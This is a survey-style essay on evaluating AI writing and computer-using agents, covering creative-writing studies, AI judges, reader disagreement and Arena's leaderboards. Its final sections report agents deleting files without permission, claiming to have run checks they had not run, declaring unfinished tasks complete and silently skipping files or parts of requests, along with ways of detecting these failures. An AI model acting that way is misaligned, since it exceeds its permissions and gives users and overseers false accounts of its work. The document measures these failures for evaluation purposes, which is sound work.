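A check covers much less in fiction. One task in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) asks for a story about a maintenance worker on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive. The story must address her as "you", contain the phrase "cold silicon dawn", reveal that she is an android and end as she opens a room of sleeping children. A program can find the phrase, and a person or an AI judge can confirm the other three requirements. A story can meet all four and still be dull, which fits the CreativePreferences finding that programs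 and written criteria miss more of what readers like in stories than in programming answers.

### Stories that meet their requirements

Singh, Eyasir and colleagues gave 160 story-writing tasks to six small open-weight models. Each model received every task twice, once with all the requirements in one message and once with them spread over five to nine messages, so that it had to keep revising its story. AI judges scored how well each final story met its requirements, from 0 to 1, and rated its structure and four other qualities from 1 to 5. The judges were not told how the model had received the requirements.

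Giving the instructions gradually lowered the average requirement score from 0.85 to 0.74 and the average structure rating from 3.23 to 2.76. In 180 pairs, both stories met their requirements equally well, so a checklist would have scored them as ties. Yet the stories with gradual instructions were rated 0.24 points lower on structure (95% interval 0.14 to 0.34), the same on craft, and 0.36 points higher on originality.

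The researchers also combined requirements (A) and structure (S) in one score:

Creative Integrity = A × (S − 1) / 4

Multiplying the requirements score by the structure rating stops a high value for one from making up for a low value for the other. A story that meets every requirement but has the lowest structure rating scores 0. When instructions were given gradually, the models kept an average of 71% of their original score, ranging from 45% for Granite 4 H Tiny to 88% for Gemma 4 12B.

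Three volunteers then rated 50 of the pairs without knowing which story was which. They also preferred the structure of the stories with complete instructions, by 35 pairs to 10, with five ties. But they agreed very little on individual ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure similar to kappa, was 0.20 for structure and 0.04 for originality. One reader's originality score for one story is therefore almost useless, although an average over many stories can still show a difference.

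A separate test compared one AI judge with people on 30 pairs. One person rated each pair on a five-way scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better", with a tie in the middle. The judge and the person favoured the same side, or both chose a tie, on 63.3% of pairs for following the constraints (19 pairs, 95% interval about 46–78%) and 40.0% for writing quality (12 pairs, about 25–58%). These intervals are wide and overlap, so the test is only weak evidence that quality is harder to judge than constraints. With one rater per pair, it is also unclear whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the judge did.

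When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, the judge kept its verdict on quality in 83% of pairs. However, it agreed with people on only 40%. An evaluator who tested only for position bias would have found the judge reassuringly consistent and missed its low agreement with people.

### LitBench

Larger datasets give a better estimate of how well AI judges predict readers' choices. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, paired stories that people had written for the same prompt on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. The test set has 2,480 pairs and the training set 43,827. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one, but the researchers first dealt with some of the other reasons for upvotes:

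- Each story needed at least ten upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%.
- The winner had to be the newer story, so it could not have won by being online for longer.
- The winner was still the longer story in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

Applying the timing and length rules helped more than adding data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy on the test set. When trained on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but not the length rule, it reached 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

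The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of pairs, and the best judges trained on LitBench reached 78%. Training a judge to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Fein and colleagues then tested their best reward model on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, the model selected the best and worst of 64 stories, and 10–13 people read both. They preferred the story the model rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. That margin is small for the top and bottom of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

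The 78% is based on upvote totals, which combine many readers' votes, while the 57% is based on individual readers, who may disagree so much that no judge could predict their choices well. Neither figure estimates how often a judge would pick the better of two recent models.

### WritingPreferenceBench

On Reddit, a story may lose to another because of clumsy grammar rather than weak storytelling. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a dataset of paired answers meant to exclude such differences. Twenty models answered requests in 51 categories, from product manuals to poems. The researchers discarded about 15% of the answers because they contained serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or ignored the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the dataset only if the scores were at least one point apart,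 two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better and the lengths did not differ greatly. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

Most automatic judges did little better than guessing. In the paper, ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy across both languages, and AI judges averaged 53.9%. The table shows averages for each language, calculated from the paper's results.

| | English, average | English, best | Chinese, average | Chinese, best |
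|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary reward models | 52% | 62.6% | 53% | 55.6% |
| Three reward models that reason first | 67% | 81.8% | 62% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen AI judges | 55% | 68.7% | 52% | 62.7% |

The paper's summary reports a score of 81.8% for reward models that reason first, but only one of the three scored that high. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% on the same English pairs. Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, but leaving one of them out would hardly change the average.

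Reasoning did not clearly help the general-purpose judges. Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0% in English and o3 48.1%, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which does not reason at length, had the highest score, 68.7%. The paper concludes that reasoning gives no systematic advantage, but it counts two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, as standard models and does not test the same judge with and without reasoning. The results therefore show that a reasoning model can be a poor judge of writing, but they do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

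Without the checkable differences, functional documents were not reliably easier to judge than fiction. The 14 judges averaged 62% on functional documents and 53% on fiction in English, but 46% and 66% in Chinese. Some genres also have too few pairs to support conclusions. The accuracies highlighted in the paper range from 18.2% to 81.8%, but the scores for Chinese poetry imply only about 11 pairs, so these would be two and nine correct answers.

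The length control is also incomplete, because the preferred English answers vary three times as much in length as the rejected ones. Still, the low scores are a good reason not to let an untested AI judge decide which of two competent texts is better written.

### Expert and lay readers

Human readers do not share one standard either. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human and AI excerpts blind, and no writer judged their own work.

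In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

| AI excerpts | Readers | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style | Agreement on quality (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Experts | 27% | 29% | 0.41 |
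| Instructions only | General readers | 57% | 51% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 58% | 74% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 70% | 80% | 0.12 |

The percentages in the first two rows are calculated from odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For the experts' first judgment of quality, the odds ratio is 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But it compares the odds of choosing the AI excerpt with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of votes for AI:

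Odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the AI excerpt won about 27% of votes, so voters preferred the human excerpt by less than three to one. The formula also reproduces the percentages that the paper gives for the fine-tuned models.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to report the same experts' choices. It reports that they preferred human writing in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterwards. These percentages correspond to 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, so they probably count the majority choice of the three experts who read each pair. Counting majorities enlarges a lead, so if each expert independently prefers the human excerpt 73% of the time, a majority of three will prefer it 82% of the time.

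The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers mostly wrote about flow and clarity, often saying that an excerpt was easier to follow. Experts discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences worked.

The experts may have recognised some of the AI writing. A detection program identified 97% of the AI excerpts written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés partly explained why the experts disliked text that the program could detect. If the experts could also spot AI prose, their 27% may partly reflect their opinion of AI authorship. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them.

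That experiment appears to be the one reported in 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article about research at Villanova University. The experiment had 1,682 readers but only six stories, three by people and three AI versions of the same stories. With that many readers, it can measure precisely how people responded to those six stories, but three pairs are weak evidence about fiction in general.

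Earlier studies are consistent with a split between experts and other readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two studies in which average readers rated AI above human writers and two in which literary experts rated human writers above AI. In a blind *New York Times* quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

The 2025 comparison used AI models from 2024, and imitating an author for 450 words is a narrow test. Newer models might win over the experts without fine-tuning, or might fail to win over either group with a full novel. Even so, the disagreement between the groups is a reason not to simply choose the cheapest readers.

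### Whether thinking first improves writing

In OpenAI's 2024 test, raters did not prefer o1-preview for personal writing, possibly because it had practised mainly on problems whose answers could be checked automatically. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained small models to write a long chain of thought before answering, then scored the answers with a reward model based on human preferences rather than automatic checks. They also trained a counterpart to each model in the same way but without the thinking.

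The table shows the results of the paper's main training method on Creative Writing v3, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 scores 96 story chapters on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Starting model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no example answers first | 47.5 | 49.0 |
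| Qwen2.5-7B, no example answers first | 50.7 | 54.0 |

Thinking raised the score in five of six comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points across all six. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, also did worse with thinking under two other reward models, losing almost 8 points under the weaker one. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan first, without training it to do so, lowered its score from 59.4 to 54.8.

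Bhaskar and colleagues also tested four reasoning models that other developers had trained on mathematics. These scored between 40.1 and 68.4. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.0 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8, and three of the four mathematics models scored higher than the Instruct model from their own family. The researchers concluded that such models do not write well, but the results do not show that training on mathematics harmed their writing, because the models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

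*R2-Write* (2026) compared open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series, with versions that do not think first. Thinking raised scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than in mathematics. *COIG-Writer* (2025) trained models on reconstructions of the reasoning behind good texts, which raised a Chinese creative-writing score from 35.78% to 62.75%. Results in English were about 16 points lower than in Chinese, so an evaluator should test a model in the language it will write in.

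Training can also make a model's writing less varied. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 with rewards for their performance on a word-association task. An AI judge scored their stories higher afterwards, but the smallest model's vocabulary was half as varied on a separate test of word choice. Readers can notice such a loss of variety only if they read several stories by the same model and see the same details recur.

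There is little evidence from human readers. In a blind ranking of answers to 50 general requests, Bhaskar and colleagues preferred the thinking model to its counterpart 62% of the time (95% interval about 48–74%). The sample was too small to rule out a tie, and the requests were not specifically for creative writing. It is not yet known whether thinking makes readers prefer the prose of today's largest reasoning models.

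The preference reward more clearly hurt the model's ability to follow simple rules. On a test of rules such as "do not use commas", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75.6 to 57.1 after training with thinking and to 61.2 after training without it. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which has difficulty telling whether an answer follows such rules, even though a program could check for commas.

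### Whether AI judges favour predictable prose

Most of these writing scores come from AI judges trained in much the same way as the models they score. If that training makes models write more predictably and also prefer predictable writing when they judge, the scores would not reflect a loss of originality. This bias differs from self-preference because the judge would favour predictable prose whoever wrote it.

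Nik Khah and Bahreini tested the idea in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Both developers had published copies from several stages of training, so the researchers could have each copy write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

They measured predictability by giving each story to a language model one token at a time. If the model gave the next token a probability of p, its surprise is −ln(p). A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3. A lower average means a more predictable story. For each judge, they then estimated:

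P(judge picks X) = a + b × (surprise of X − surprise of Y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

Training made the stories more predictable. Their surprisal per token, measured with a model from the other family, fell by 7–9% for OLMo-2 and 24–25% for Zephyr. But on the question of which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point. Ten prompts were too few, however, to rule out an increase of about 5 points on pairs with very different predictability.

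They found larger problems in other tests. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained judges became more likely to choose the longer story, and they could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", every judge passed this test. But none could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt; their accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%.

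An important weakness of the study is that each pair compared stories from different stages of training, which makes it hard to separate a preference for predictability from a preference for later models. The researchers tried to fix this with pairs from a single model, but the less predictable stories often contradicted themselves. When the two researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that did the same might just be choosing the story that made sense. The results also cover only small models, and larger judges could have different preferences.

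### A protocol for comparing two models' writing

1. **List the stated requirements and check only those.** If the request sets a limit of 800 words, count them. Do not add measures of "good style" such as a varied vocabulary, which went with lower quality in *COIG-Writer*. Someone should also confirm that each text answers its prompt. Report the share of texts that meet every requirement separately from the votes.
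2. **Choose readers who resemble the intended audience.** Customers should judge letters to customers, and editors should judge stories for a literary magazine. If both experts and general readers take part, give each group its own win rate.
3. **Have readers finish the whole text.** An opening page cannot show whether an ending works. Use the length and layout that the real audience will get, and ask a simple question about the ending before the vote. Decide beforehand what to do with votes from people who get it wrong.
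4. **Ask which text they would rather have read, then why.** A sentence or two is enough to show whether readers were responding to the plot or to a distracting error. Afterwards, ask whether they thought a person or an AI wrote each text, and whether they recognised a model.
5. **Show some readers several texts by the same model.** Five stories from similar prompts will reveal repeated names, plots and endings that a single pair cannot.
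6. **Use several readers per pair.** Three readers on each of 100 pairs is a reasonable start. If they agree as much as the experts did before fine-tuning (kappa 0.41), the 300 votes are worth about 165 independent ones, for a margin of about ±8 points. If they agree as little as the general readers did (0.08), the margin is about ±6 points, because each extra reader adds more new information. At 250 words a minute, reading two 3,000-word stories takes 24 minutes, so the whole test needs 120 hours of reading.
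7. **Publish the disagreement.** Give the number of pairs on which all three readers agreed, as well as the win rate. Suppose model A gets 180 of 300 votes, or 60%. It could have won 80 pairs by two votes to one and lost the other 20 by the same margin, so that readers disagreed about every pair. Or it could have won 60 pairs unanimously and lost 40 unanimously. In that case the readers agree about what is good, and the evaluator should find out what the 40 prompts that model B won have in common.

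## Combining automatic checks, votes and records of real use

It is better to score the same outputs with both automatic checks and human votes. If a test score comes from one set of tasks and a win rate from another, an evaluator cannot tell whether they disagree because of the tasks or the methods. With shared outputs, a program checks both models' answers to each request, and a rater who has not seen the results chooses between them. The evaluator can then group the votes by the results of the automatic check.

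### The same 400 pairs scored twice

In this example with invented figures, a company asks models A and B the same 400 questions about its sales, each with one right answer. Raters read both full replies to each question and must pick one.

| Result of the check | Pairs | Votes for A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Neither correct | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Only A correct | 60 | 48 | 80% |
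| Only B correct | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All pairs | 400 | 244 | 61% |

A wins the vote with 61%, but B answers more questions correctly on the automatic check, 300 to A's 260. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. The 61% has a margin of about ±5 points, and McNemar's test gives (60 − 100)² / 160 = 10, well above the threshold of 3.84.

In the 240 pairs where both or neither are correct, A wins 65%, so raters like something about A's replies that the check does not measure. In the 160 pairs with one correct answer, raters choose it 108 times, or 67.5%. Correctness therefore affects their votes, but they choose the correct answer 80% of the time when it is A's and only 60% when it is B's. If they had always chosen the correct answer in these pairs, A's overall win rate would have been 54%, too close to 50% to show a preference for either model.

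The evaluator should first read the 40 pairs in which raters preferred an answer from A that the check marked wrong. The raters may have missed a convincing error, as people did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, or noticed it and still found A's reply more useful. The check may also have rejected a good answer. Telling the raters the correct figure and asking again would help separate these explanations. The evaluator should also review the 12 pairs in which raters preferred an answer from B that was marked wrong, because corrections based only on the first 40 pairs could only help A.

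The choice of model depends on whether the check can run in daily use. Tests for code often can, so a company could catch A's failures before anyone relies on them and still benefit from its better replies. A check that needs a stored answer can't be used on a new question, so A's extra errors would reach users.

Other combinations call for different follow-up tests:

| Check | Votes | What this suggests | Next test |
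|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead | A ahead | Correctness may explain the votes | Compute the win rate where both are correct |
| A ahead | Even | Raters miss errors or don't mind them | Show raters the errors and ask again |
| Even | A ahead | A is better in ways the check omits, or only looks better | Put both answers in the same plain format |
| A ahead | B ahead | Convincing errors, a faulty check or a quality the check omits | Have experts review the pairs in conflict |
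| Even | Even | The models are similar, or the test is too easy or too small | Use harder requests or more of them |

### Arena's factuality ranking

Visitors to Arena ask questions that have no answer key, so the site cannot split its votes by correctness in this way. It can check the facts in the answers, however. On 14 July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, in three steps:

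1. A system takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts each claim that someone could verify on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, but "the current president is doing a good job" does not.
2. AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using claims with verified labels, so that claims rated at 80% should be true about 80% of the time.
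3. The system averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result between 0 and 1.

If tA and tB are the two averages, the result for A is:

F = 1 / (1 + e^(−(tA − tB) / s))

Arena sets s so that these results vary as much as the human votes do. It then looks for the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the votes and the factual results together, by minimising:

(1 − w) × misfit to votes + w × misfit to factual results

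There is also a small penalty for extreme scores. The weight w is 25% by default.

With only two models and no penalty, the combined win rate is roughly the weighted average of the vote and fact results. If A wins 64% of votes but averages 0.40 on facts, its combined win rate is 0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 40%, or 58%. Its lead falls from 100 Elo points to 56. B would take first place only if the weight on facts exceeded about 58%.

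An answer with no checkable claims needs a separate rule. If the other answer's claims are true overall, the two tie on facts. If they are false overall, the other answer loses. If neither answer makes checkable claims, only the vote counts. A model therefore cannot lose factual points by avoiding checkable claims, but it will probably lose votes.

Arena labelled more than 2 million claims from roughly 170,000 comparisons. In ordinary chats, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions.

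Most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight on facts increased. OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. These results cover only models available in July, so they do not show how the latest ones would move.

Across models, factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference. Voters may not notice false claims, or may accept a few in exchange for a fuller answer. In the averages, a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and an answer with nine true claims out of ten scores lower than an answer whose only claim is true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the checking "very pedantic", which is one reason for keeping the weight at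 25%.

The ranking also leaves out false claims about the model's own work, such as "I ran all tests and they passed", because nobody can verify them on the web. These can be the most important claims an AI agent makes.

### Computer Agent Arena

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) collected votes on agents that operate a computer. A user sets up a Windows or Ubuntu desktop and writes a task, and two unnamed agents attempt it on identical copies of that desktop. The user watches both recordings, judges whether each agent did the task correctly, and picks the better one or declares a tie. After filtering, 2,201 votes from 1,058 people remained, covering 12 agents that are now old.

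Users' preferences depended mainly on correctness. The correlation between the agents' ratings and the share of their work that users marked correct is 0.98, calculated from the published leaderboard. Some of this correlation may come from the study's design, because the same person made both judgments and may have been readier to mark work correct if they liked the agent.

Yet the votes ranked the agents differently from fixed benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked above OpenAI's Operator and ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 in the votes, but below both on two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, had a reported success rate of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks with automatic checks. Users marked only 41.8% of its attempts correct, and it came fifth in the votes.

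These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. Users' requests averaged about 17 words, and many had no single right result. Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of these requests by whether they resembled OSWorld tasks. The ranking differed between the two groups, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the similar requests. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that people and automatic checks would disagree about the same attempt. A direct test would run automatic checks on the recordings that users voted on.

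CoAct-1 may also have been at a disadvantage because users couldn't see some of its work. Its code sometimes failed without any sign on the screen, and a screen recording would show successful code just as poorly.

The votes also contain information that a check of the final result would miss. When both agents were correct, neither speed nor the number of steps had a consistent effect on preference. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Better agents may be better at knowing when to ask, so asking a question may not itself win votes. An experiment could test this by randomly allowing or forbidding questions on the same tasks.

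Small differences in the ranking are uncertain. The paper's power analysis assumes more than 200 votes per pair of agents, but the 2,201 votes average only 33 for each of the 66 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model reduces this uncertainty by pooling evidence across pairs, but the 27-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to a win rate of only 54%.

### Agent Arena

Pairwise voting becomes impractical when a job takes hours, because few people will supervise it twice. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, instead assigns a random model to each session and records what happens (Arena, 2026). The user works with one agent without knowing which model runs it. Random assignment matters because people who chose their own model might give the hardest jobs to the strongest one.

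For each signal, such as whether the user approved the result, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model. In words, this is the average outcome of the model's sessions minus the average outcome of all sessions, weighted to correct for some models appearing more often. In symbols, as Arena defines it:

τ̂(t) = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ (sessions with model t) − Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ (all sessions)

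wᵢ = q(Tᵢ) / pᵢ(Tᵢ)

Here Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, Tᵢ is the model assigned to it, and pᵢ is the probability of that assignment. q is the model's probability in the baseline, where all models are usually equally likely. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight.

In an invented example with two models, A succeeds in 180 of 300 sessions (60%) and B in 40 of 100 (40%). Sessions were assigned to A with probability 0.75 and to B with probability 0.25, so each A session has a weight of 0.5/0.75 and each B session has a weight of 0.5/0.25. Each model then has a total weight of 200, and the baseline is 50% instead of the unweighted 55%. A's effect is +10 points and B's is −10.

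The first leaderboard averaged five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** the user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needs after one fails through its own mistake. Bash is a program for running text commands.
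- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tries to use a tool that does not exist.

GPT-5.5 at high effort led with a net improvement of 10.7%, and Grok 4.3 was last with −25.1%. Each figure is an average of different signals, so 10.7% does not mean 10.7 more completed tasks per hundred.

Arena updated the method on 18 November 2026. The new Agent Arena Index gives equal weight to Task Completion (formerly confirmed success), Bash Reliability (formerly bash recovery), praise versus complaint, and steerability, and it drops tool hallucination (Arena, 2026). Arena describes Bash Reliability once as whether the agent causes an error and once as how few retries it needs afterwards. These are different qualities, since an agent that rarely causes errors could still recover slowly when it does.

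Even with random assignment, some signals can give a biased comparison between models. Steerability, for example, is measured only in sessions where the user corrected the agent, and the model affects which sessions those are. Suppose model A needs correcting in 10 sessions out of 100, all 10 of them difficult, and resolves the problem in 5. Model B needs correcting in 40 out of 100 and resolves the problem in 28. B scores higher on steerability, 70% to 50%, although it leaves 12 sessions unresolved and A leaves only 5. Reporting unresolved corrections as a share of all sessions would avoid this problem.

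Arena may also switch a session to another model if a response is likely to fail. An evaluator copying the design should count such a session against the model first assigned to it, because dropping the session would hide some of that model's failures.

### Success that the user cannot check

A click on "approve" shows that the user accepted the work. That may be a fair test of a web page, because the user can notice a broken button. But if an agent reports that it has reviewed 60 contracts, a user who has not read them can judge only the report.

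Two hypothetical agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A completes 70 and admits that it failed the other 30. Agent B completes 80 but claims to have completed all 100, and users notice only half of the 20 false claims. Users therefore confirm success on 70% of A's tasks and 90% of B's, so B's real lead of 10 points appears as 20. Random assignment cannot correct this, because it fairly estimates each agent's effect on user approval, including approval won by false claims.

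The Arena Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, detects such failures in records of real sessions. Its three signals are unauthorised action (going beyond the user's request or permissions), false attribution (attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts) and deceptive completion (claiming that an unfinished task is complete).

Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they had not run. It also found that models had improved between generations, and named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, several OpenAI models ranked near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, so the three named models were not the top three.

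Other evidence suggests that false reports are common on some tasks. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with the transcripts. In two-thirds of runs, the agent did not open every file. In about four-fifths of those, it did not tell the user, so in roughly half of all runs the agent left files unopened without saying so. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs where they overclaimed as in runs where they covered every file.

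Severe cases seem much rarer in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found serious misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The two rates are compatible because long file reviews encourage skipping and the 2% covers only severe cases. In Agent Arena's launch data, agents silently dropped part of the task in 8% of multi-part requests.

Evaluators can check for some false claims automatically. If an agent writes that all tests passed, a program can search the record for a test command run after the last code change and check whether it succeeded. A missing command is strong evidence of a false claim only if the record is complete, and a command that ran may still have tested the wrong thing.

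### How to weight the signals

The weights should depend on how much harm each kind of failure does. In the example of the two invented agents, if each failure the user knows about wastes 10 minutes, A's 30 failures waste 300 minutes. B's 10 noticed failures waste 100 minutes, so B is the better choice only if the later damage from each of its 10 unnoticed failures is equivalent to less than 20 lost minutes. B may be fine for a rough draft that someone will rewrite anyway, but A is clearly safer for a booking system that could lose reservations for a week.

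Using equal weights avoids this calculation but still assumes a result for it. Three of the four signals in the Agent Arena Index (Task Completion, praise and steerability) depend on the user's reaction. A model that convinces users more often than it should can score higher on all three, and the failures counted in the Alignment Index do not lower its Agent Arena Index score.

A combined score can also hide the difference a buyer cares about. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 1,487 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,380 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 1,329, all at maximum effort. On Task Completion alone, Sonnet 5.5 is first with 1,346 and Fable 5.2 second with 1,338. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable 5.2 and $8.38 with Sonnet 5.5. A company that mostly needs finished tasks has little reason to pay about four times as much for Fable 5.2,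 but one that spends hours correcting agents should look at the other signals too.

Reporting signals separately also shows when one improves and another doesn't. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that recent models have become better at matching their confidence to their overall accuracy, but not consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they will solve from those they won't. An average of the two measures could rise even if users were no better able to tell which results to check.

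The case for a single score is that 69 models are hard to compare on four signals, and harder still when accuracy, cost and alignment are added. Separate scores also let each developer advertise whichever one it leads. A combined ranking is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist if the evaluator publishes the parts and the weights. It also helps to show how the order changes with the weights, as Arena did for factuality, because the exact weights hardly matter if the same model leads under every plausible weighting.

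Some failures should not be averaged with other results. A company that cannot tolerate an unauthorised deletion should set a maximum rate and reject any model that exceeds it, however much users like the model. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent sessions with no cases, because a model with exactly that rate would still have a 5% chance of producing none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Even the Alignment Index would have only about 3,300 sessions per model if they were divided equally.
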